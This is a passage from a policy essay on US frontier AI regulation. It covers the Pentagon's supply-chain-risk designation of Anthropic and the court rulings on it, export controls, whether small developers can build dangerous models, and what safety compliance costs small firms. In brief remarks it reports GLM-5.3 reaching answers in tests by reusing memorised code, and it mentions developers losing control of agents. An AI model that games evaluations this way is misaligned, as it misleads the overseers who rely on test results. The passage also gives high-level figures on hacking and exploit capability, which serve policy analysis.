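| Did it owe Anthropic a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The difference in wording explains much of the conflict. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the other court's conclusions. They accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build more refusals into future models. Anthropic's lack of access to existing models doesn't address that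 fear. A better answer is that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, although tests can miss problems.

But the courts also drew different conclusions about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government's remaining argument was that it had lost "trust" in Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Trump had called the company "radical left" and Hegseth had promised a "more patriotic" replacement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still telling Amodei they were "very close" to a contract. The appeals majority pointed out that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy about safety, and ended the relationship only when the company refused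 its terms.

The government's best argument is that no army should have to depend on a supplier that may refuse it. Michael repeated this argument in a 20 November television interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. She objected to the much wider penalties, especially the order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. That distinction seems right, because a customer can change suppliers for almost any reason, but a government that also drives away a company's other customers is punishing the company.

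The appeals court's reading gives officials wide discretion over whom to punish. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off nonpaying customers or send updates could also count as a supply-chain risk. If nearly every supplier meets the definition, officials can select one for its politics without mentioning them. Judge Karen Henderson gave a similar warning in her dissent. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute supported Anthropic in the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, 2026).

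On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

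OpenAI has also complained of being singled out. California sued the company and its foundation on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that they had endangered the public (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had found the same problem. But California is relying on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, which apply to a company whoever owns it. The state must also prove its allegations before it gets a remedy, whereas Hegseth's penalties took effect before Anthropic could answer them.

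### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export controls, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. These controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but they can also treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

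The government cited national security because it was concerned about the models' cybersecurity abilities. It withdrew the order on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access resumed the next day.

There is only weak evidence that the order, which came a few months after the Pentagon's designation, was further punishment. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 that month, which suggests it was worried about powerful models in general. However, Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request, and outsiders had no published standard for judging whether that difference was fair. The group calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. It wants clear standards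 and a defined procedure for halting a model, free of "political whims". Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

Procedural requirements protect companies only if courts enforce them. Before excluding a supplier under Section 3252, the Defense Secretary must consult purchasing officials, find in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors, and Judge Lin held that they mattered. According to Anthropic's petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the appeals majority in the parallel case under the 2018 law treated procedural shortcomings as harmless because a proper process would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Under that reasoning, the procedure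 protects a company least when the official has already made up his mind.

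## Can small developers build dangerous systems?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would put the main duties on developers that spend over $1 billion a year, while Chilson sees no reason to treat a dangerous model differently because its developer is poor. Their disagreement hardly matters if only the largest developers can build dangerous systems, because a size exemption would then excuse only harmless developers. If small developers can build them too, an exemption reduces safety somewhat, and how much depends on how soon they catch up with the largest ones.

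Much of the recent evidence is about Z.ai, a Beijing developer that publishes its models' weights and is small by revenue but large by valuation. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of California's threshold for full duties. By July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

### More models above the threshold

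Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and over 200 by 2030. Epoch's researchers projected the computation used in each year's largest training run from spending on hardware, the computation a dollar buys and the length of the run. They then assumed that other models' training computation would compare with the largest model's roughly as it did from 2010 to 2024, and counted the models above the threshold.

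Epoch's forecast varies widely with its assumptions. For the start of 2027, the low scenario gives about 10 models and the high scenario about 80. For 2030, the middle scenario gives 235, but the total is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. The forecast covers only publicly known models that meet Epoch's test of being notable. It counts a model and its later versions as one if they share the same initial training.

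*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. It uses Epoch's data too, so it is only partly an independent check.

Both forecasts count models, not developers, and one company can train many models. In Epoch's middle scenario, only 11 models in 2030 are trained with more than a tenth of the computation used in that year's largest run. So although training runs of 10^26 operations will probably become common, that gives little reason to think small developers will catch up with the leaders.

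### Doing more with less computation

Small developers could also build a model with dangerous abilities without a very large training run. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, compared how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, or in 17 to 47 months across the confidence interval.

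The data measure how well models predict text, not how well they hack, and end before reasoning models appeared. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the measured gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If they are right, small developers gain less from better methods than the measured average.

Z.ai nevertheless seems to have done well with modest computation. Its GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations by the formula given earlier. That is below even the European threshold. Z.ai trained its later models further, but they would need nearly fifteen times as much computation as GLM-5 to reach the American threshold.

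Distillation is another way to save computation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". It is unclear how much this helped them. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

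If distillation explains most of Chinese developers' progress, large developers can slow the spread of dangerous abilities by controlling who uses their models and how much. That would be a reason to put duties on large developers. Such controls will achieve less if the progress comes mostly from Chinese developers' own research.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are useful evidence because outsiders can test them freely. Researchers usually find the closed model that performs about as well and count the months between the two releases.

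Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January 2026 on a general index of ability. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI later judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions or very similar material. CAISI's results show a similar contrast. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 92.9% scored by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in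 another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* included 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them. But its simulated networks have no defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

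The lag also matters to developers much smaller than Z.ai. Once a model's weights are public, a firm with a few employees can start from a model it could never have afforded to train, and it may not need a data centre to run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

### After Claude Mythos Preview

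A major reason Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 was the model's ability to develop exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that it could combine several partial attacks into a complete one. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them less clear.

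OpenAI, another large developer, released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview and came close to matching it. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved more hacking puzzles than Mythos Preview but did worse at building exploits.

Chinese developers took longer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was still far behind the strongest American models. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The American models could run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. That is plausible because a developer cannot easily copy a skill if the stronger model refuses to demonstrate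 it or is available only to vetted users.

If so, the obstacle did not hold Z.ai back for long. The company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to release it publicly about two weeks later. Anthropic then tested it on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, as Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Z.ai has a fifth of the revenue that triggers full duties in California, yet on this test it took less than five months to match the ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release.

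That was within the range experts expected. Most assessments in mid-2026 held that China already had such models or would have them in slightly less than a year, according to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*.

Other estimates of GLM-5.3's lag vary: CAISI estimated about four months on its combined hacking tests, and Epoch estimated six to seven. Irregular, the testing firm involved in the 2026 break-ins, ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months earlier.

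The leading developers had also advanced by then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, non-identical assessment by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, though the two models were about equal at finding and confirming flaws.

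Irregular found a reason to discount some of the results. When GLM-5.3 searched for flaws that Irregular's researchers had planted in open-source code, it used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs examined. Memory is less likely to explain what Epoch's researchers found in October, when they gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned fixes from six releases of the browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

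Z.ai achieved this with the same base model as GLM-5.2, by adding more reinforcement learning on longer and more varied tasks, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Epoch's forecast would count GLM-5.2 and the new model as a single model, although Anthropic was much more worried about the new one.

### Start-ups with money but no sales

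OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Unlike Z.ai, which has customers, the company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and it reportedly had around 20 employees. At the rental price used earlier, a training run of 10^27 operations, ten times the American threshold, would cost about $560 million, less than a fifth of what the company had raised.

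A threshold based on sales will not cover a start-up as long as it keeps to such a plan. California's law does not define gross revenue, so interest on the company's savings might count. But $3 billion at 4% would earn $120 million a year, far below the $500 million threshold. A spending test, like the one in Anthropic's proposal, would cover the company once it spent enough.

A well-funded start-up could have paying customers for years before its sales reached $500 million. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, before it had a product. That October it launched a paid service for adapting models.

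Large investments show that low revenue is poor evidence of limited means, though they don't show that either company has built anything dangerous. Exempting start-ups because they cannot afford a compliance department makes sense for a seven-person firm with a few million dollars, but not for Safe Superintelligence.

### Biology models

Specialised biology models need much less computation. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, was trained on DNA instead of human language. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the same formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is about a forty-fifth of the American threshold and would cost about $1.2 million at the earlier rental price.

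In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. This is good evidence that a non-profit's model can help design something that reproduces.

This experiment is much weaker evidence that such a model could help someone cause a pandemic. The researchers started from a well-studied virus with only about 5,400 letters in its genome, whereas the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000. They also needed a laboratory and the skill to use it. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, though anyone with the weights and suitable data could try to train the model on them.

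General-purpose models pose a different biological risk, because they can explain things to people who lack expertise. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models it tested, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of how strong Z.ai's safeguards are than of how much the model would help an attacker.

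Abolishing size exemptions would not bring Evo 2 under the laws described earlier, because California's law and the EU's duties for models cover only general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences: 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2 used more than twenty times that amount. For biology, the main gap is that the California and EU rules leave out specialised models, whether the developer is a start-up, a non-profit or a university.

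### What still takes a giant

Small developers are much less likely to cause the dangers that depend on being ahead of everyone else. On current trends, the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and 1,000 times as much computation as the largest models of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. A company that hoped to seize power, or to pull away from its rivals by automating its own research, would probably need both a leading model and enough chips to run a great many copies of it.

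AISI's prices give a rough idea of the cost of running many agents. One 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A thousand GLM-5.2 agents each making one such attempt per day would cost $46,000 a day, which a modest start-up could afford for a while. A million would cost $46 million a day, or nearly $17 billion a year.

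These are advertised prices, so a developer with its own chips might pay less. The cheaper DeepSeek model would cut the yearly cost of a million agents to about $430 million, but it didn't get as far in the attack. A small developer can therefore afford a large hacking campaign with a model that is months old, but not the workforce of a million top-level AIs that Kokotajlo imagines.

Cost could become less of an obstacle. Epoch's researchers name the automation of AI research as one of the developments most likely to break current trends. A small laboratory that found a much more efficient way to train might not need hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors in companies like Safe Superintelligence are presumably betting on a discovery like this. Nobody has publicly shown that it can be done, and the largest developers could copy the method once they learned of it.

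### How long an exemption leaves a gap

Small developers' lag matters most when a danger depends on a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to break into a hospital's computers. A size exemption is then harmless until small developers reach that level. After that, the risk depends on how quickly lawmakers can change the law.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a large developer's model on 1 April 2026, and California's legislature responds in its 2027 session by extending full duties to smaller developers. The change would take effect on 1 January 2028, the usual date for a law passed in that session, which is 21 months after the ability appeared. Smaller developers would then have the ability without full duties for 21 months minus the time they took to catch up.

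| Small developers' lag | When they reach the ability | Time without full duties |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | 17 months |
| 8 months | December 2026 | 13 months |
| 12 months | April 2027 | 9 months |
| 24 months | April 2028 | None |

During the gap, a small developer with the dangerous model would have only California's basic duties. If it trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would have no duties under the Act, and changing only the revenue threshold would not add any.

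If the legislature did nothing, the gap would last until the developer outgrew the exemption. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, its revenue would reach $840 million in 2028, and Z.ai would first count as large under California's revenue test in 2029.

The exemption may do less harm than the table suggests. For the first few months, the law covers every developer that has the new ability, and AISI points out that defenders can use this time to prepare. Once one developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, another developer's similar model adds little to what criminals can do. Rules on small developers would therefore do the most good before the first such release. They could still help prevent accidents afterwards, because any developer that tests powerful agents carelessly may lose control of them, even if similar models are already public.

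People also disagree about how much harm the spread of these abilities does. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders because criminal gangs, unlike hospitals, can change tactics in a week.

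For hacking, every lag measured in 2026 was shorter than the 21 months in the example. To exempt small developers without leaving such a gap, a legislature would have to let an agency extend the duties to them as soon as tests show they have caught up, as the European Commission already can for individual models.

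## What do the rules cost small firms, and do they reduce competition?

Exempting small developers from safety duties leaves the public less protected once their models become dangerous. Legislators usually accept this because they think the duties would cost small firms too much, or drive them out and leave the market to the largest companies. Whether legislators are right depends on what compliance costs and how much harm the duties prevent.

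### The economics of an exemption

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A company has to find out what the rule requires, design its forms and train its staff, and this costs about the same whether it hires five people a year or five hundred. The benefit of most rules grows with the firm, since a minimum wage helps more workers at a large employer than at a small one. The law professor C. Steven Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), concludes that below some size, applying a rule to a firm costs more than it is worth. In his simplest model, legislators should exempt a firm if:

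size < fixed cost ÷ (benefit per unit of size − variable cost per unit of size)

Suppose a pollution rule costs every factory $100,000, plus $100 for each tonne of pollution, and each tonne would have done $300 of harm. The rule is then worth applying only to factories that emit more than 500 tonnes ($100,000 ÷ ($300 − $100)).

An exemption also has costs, because officials have to check who qualifies and some firms stay small to keep it. These costs lower the size below which exempting a firm makes sense, and sometimes they rule out an exemption altogether. Bradford would also apply a rule that prevents more harm than it costs, even to a small firm that has to close as a result. Small firms might also merge to share the cost of compliance, which he considers legitimate as long as any loss of competition is counted among the rule's costs.

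Richard Pierce, another law professor, opposed special treatment for small firms in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998). According to Bradford, he argued that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation tries to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Dry cleaning is a plausible example. Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021) suggests that four or five national chains might be better for the environment than tens of thousands of small shops that use toxic chemicals. But the pattern isn't universal. RAND researchers found fewer deaths at sites owned by small businesses than at sites of the same size owned by medium-sized companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tailored regulation may not spell relief*.

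Bradford replies that even if Pierce is right, legislators should still exempt the very smallest firms. As a factory shrinks, its pollution falls towards zero, but the fixed cost of complying with the rule stays the same. This argument holds only if harm shrinks with the firm. A start-up with no sales can train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so a developer's potential for harm doesn't fall to zero with its revenue. Bradford would measure size by whatever increases the rule's benefits, which for pollution is the amount a firm discharges. For AI, that would be something like the model's abilities and how widely people use it. His argument therefore supports exempting developers of weak models much better than it supports exempting low-revenue developers of strong ones.

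Suppose a safety duty costs each developer $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in sales and 20% for one with $10 million, so the smaller firm has good reason to complain. But whatever the firm's size, the duty is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points.

For a model that could do at most $10 million of damage, the duty would instead have to cut the yearly chance of that damage by 20 percentage points to justify its cost. If the chance of the $1 billion disaster was only 0.1% a year, removing it entirely would be worth $1 million a year, half of what the duty costs. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and this uncertainty matters more than the difference between the two firms' revenues.

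Suppose the duty forces the smaller firm to close, and the public loses $20 million a year in useful products and competition. Closing the firm would then be worthwhile only if the firm had at least a 2% chance each year of causing the $1 billion disaster.

### Estimates for AI laws

The legislature's fiscal analyses of SB 53 cover the law's cost to the state but not to developers. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year to handle the reports. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, which suggests that their extra costs would be small, whereas a newcomer would have to set up those practices from scratch.

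The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned that the bill would impose "significant costs" on responsible developers and called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive. But they wanted the bill to focus on the model's risk instead of the developer's size.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several language models to read an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply (*Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025). The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $148 an hour, a rate for cybersecurity consultants that Rinehart used elsewhere, the first year would cost between about $158,000 and $416,000. The final law should cost less because, unlike the version he tested,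 it doesn't make outside audits compulsory.

His method is not very reliable. In an earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart applied it to a proposed federal rule that would have required developers to report on their advanced models every quarter. The government expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year, or 333 for each of 15 companies. For a company's first year, Rinehart got estimates of 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. He calls his estimates "heroic" and offers them as a check on official figures, which have problems too. When Congress's audit office reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

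The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models. The organisation, which wanted stricter rules than those then under negotiation, interviewed experts from AI companies and testing organisations and used costs from other regulated industries. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 of documentation and quality management. The table compares its results with the cost of renting the chips for one training run, at the price used earlier.

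| Training compute | Compliance cost | The Future Society's estimate of total investment | Compliance as a share of investment | Renting chips for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% | $0.56 million |
| 10^25 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% | $5.6 million |
| 10^26 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% | $56 million |

The compliance cost rises by only about 70% from the smallest model to the largest, while the investment rises 33-fold. This is the kind of fixed cost Bradford describes.

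The Future Society's conclusion that these costs are negligible depends on assuming that a developer buys its chips and spends €41 million a year on staff, half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. A start-up that rents chips and employs 20 people invests far less. For such a company, compliance could add about a fifth to the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations. At 10^24, compliance would cost more than the run, although the final EU law doesn't impose its heavier duties at that level.

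Training costs far exceed compliance costs for companies at the frontier, but not for every developer that a law might cover. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of current frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars and projects that single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A compliance bill of €1.4 million hardly matters to a company spending that much. But if chips keep getting cheaper and evaluators' salaries don't fall, compliance will make up a growing share of the cost of any model just above a fixed compute threshold.

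Critics of the AI Act can point to much higher percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add as much as 17% to development costs. If both figures describe the same project, it cost only about €2.4 million to develop. The percentages differ so much mainly because some projects cost far more to develop than others.

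Frontier laws also cover few companies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that the safety chapter of the EU's code, which explains how to comply with the Act, applies to 5 to 15 companies worldwide. Laws on the use of AI can cover thousands of companies. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), Rinehart used language models to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. He thought the bill's definitions would cover almost any software used in business. A bill like that would matter far more to most small businesses than SB 53 would.

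All the estimates for frontier laws leave out some potentially large costs. The Future Society counted evaluations, documentation and quality management, but not a secure test environment, protection of the model's weights against theft, or delay. A start-up that spends $10 million a year and has to wait nine months for an evaluator would spend $7.5 million while it waited, several times the highest compliance cost in the table. Miles Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thought big companies could mostly manage the most demanding requirements in that draft, but that is little evidence of whether a company of 20 people could.

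### Evidence from other fields

SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so any impact on competition has had little time to appear. There is a longer record of how other kinds of regulation affect competition.

In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that an unusually large number had 49 employees or slightly fewer. They fitted an economic model to this pattern and estimated that the rules cost larger firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn’t always beautiful* explains that the rules discouraged firms near the threshold from growing and raised costs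 for those that stayed above it. Later French research suggests that some firms had only under-reported their staff, in which case the threshold did less economic damage than it appeared to.

A revenue threshold for AI is unlikely to have the same effect. A developer with $490 million in sales would be foolish to stop growing to avoid a $2 million duty. Far fewer firms are near that threshold, and the cost is mostly fixed rather than rising with each worker. A compute threshold is easier to stay under, because a developer might stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and end up with a model that is only slightly less capable. The French evidence is therefore a better warning about compute thresholds than about revenue thresholds.

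Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, compared American industries with different amounts of federal regulation. They found that 10% more restrictions in an industry were associated with about 0.5% fewer small firms, but no similar change in the number of large ones. They measured regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules, which gives a minor filing duty the same weight as a ban. Their result supports the general worry that regulation hurts small firms, but because it is an average across industries, it is not much help in predicting how one disclosure law would affect AI developers.

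The closest comparison with AI may be the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which regulators began to enforce in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. Within a week of the start of enforcement, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained market share. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely.

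The GDPR applied to a huge number of firms, whereas frontier laws cover a few, but customers might react to both in a similar way. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers may prefer the one with a published safety framework and an outside audit, even if the law exempts the other. An exemption would not protect a start-up from losing that contract, and a cheap way to prove that its model is safe might help it more.

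Banking provides evidence that exemptions can be dangerous, but it doesn't show how rules affect competition. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, five years after Congress raised the size threshold for the strictest supervision. In a review that April, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers, followed by its own supervisors. It also concluded that the looser rules had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed about 9% more in easily sold assets than it had in December 2022, and about 17% more than it had in February 2023.

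Others doubt that this would have saved it. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next, far more than the missing assets would have covered. Supervisors also knew about many of the bank's problems, having issued 31 warnings that it had yet to resolve. Defenders of the 2018 law conclude that supervisors failed to use the powers they had. Still, the bank might have taken fewer risks if it had been under stricter supervision from the start, though nobody can test this.

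The 2018 law let the Federal Reserve keep strict standards for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, which would have included Silicon Valley Bank, but in 2019 the Fed chose to relax many of them. Similarly, an agency with the power to regulate smaller AI developers may not use it in time.

### Ways to help small developers

Legislators can reduce the burden on small developers without exempting them, for example by phasing in the duties. The EU's rules for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. New York also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

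Delays like these also give the largest companies extra time, and do nothing for a start-up founded after they end. A grace period that begins when a developer crosses the threshold would help newcomers more. SB 53 has a short one built in because its threshold is based on the previous year's revenue. A frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March does not have full duties until the following January.

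A long grace period would be risky because small developers' models have recently trailed the leaders in hacking by only months. Phasing in requirements makes more sense for published frameworks and formal audits than for containment or incident reporting, which matter as soon as a model is dangerous. The Californian business groups proposed another kind of leniency, giving developers 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. This would suit a late or incomplete document, but a correction would do little good after a model has escaped.

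Small developers could also share evaluators. Bradford notes that small American firms already buy standardised pension plans from outside providers, which spread the cost of designing them over many customers. The Future Society estimates that a team of five evaluators costs about €1.45 million a year. A start-up that needs the team for three months would pay about €360,000 if other developers paid for the other nine.

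Sharing works only if there are enough evaluators. amuseonx proposes letting developers take valid test results from one evaluator to another, so that they do not have to repeat a year of work, and requiring evaluators to give written reasons when they reject a model. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office check every year whether there were enough evaluators and whether new ones could enter the market, but amuseonx thinks this would come too late if a few firms already controlled it. If many developers share one evaluator, a danger it misses could also go unnoticed at all of them.

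Governments can make compliance cheaper by telling developers exactly what to do. The EU's code includes a standard form for documenting a model, which the think tank interface describes as user-friendly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies that sign and follow the code face less administrative work than those that prove compliance in other ways. Specific instructions help small developers most, since they are the least able to pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty.

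Separate laws can reduce this saving. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. Bradford observes that firms save money when the same staff can meet several similar requirements. If the two states accepted the same report, a developer could write it once and send it to both within 72 hours.

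Governments could also spend public money to help small developers. California plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups, and a report on its design is due by January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Cheap computing would help small developers compete, but it would not ensure that their models are tested for danger. A government could instead pay for the testing. Giving 20 small developers $1 million each per year would cost $20 million a year, less than half the rental cost of one training run of 10^26 operations.

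A subsidy would let a start-up meet the same safety standard as a large company without giving up a fifth of its revenue. It would not justify a pointless requirement, since taxpayers would then pay for it instead of the firm. Low revenue alone should not qualify a company for a subsidy, since a start-up like Safe Superintelligence could easily pay for its own evaluations. If a small firm has a dangerous model and little money, subsidizing its tests would protect the public better than exempting it from them.

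## Do ownership and leadership predict how open and careful a developer is?

People who would trust a charity, a public laboratory or a company with a well-regarded founder to regulate itself expect these developers to behave better than others when the law doesn't require it. The evidence on AI companies comes mainly from two indexes. One scores what companies disclose, and the other scores how safely they operate.

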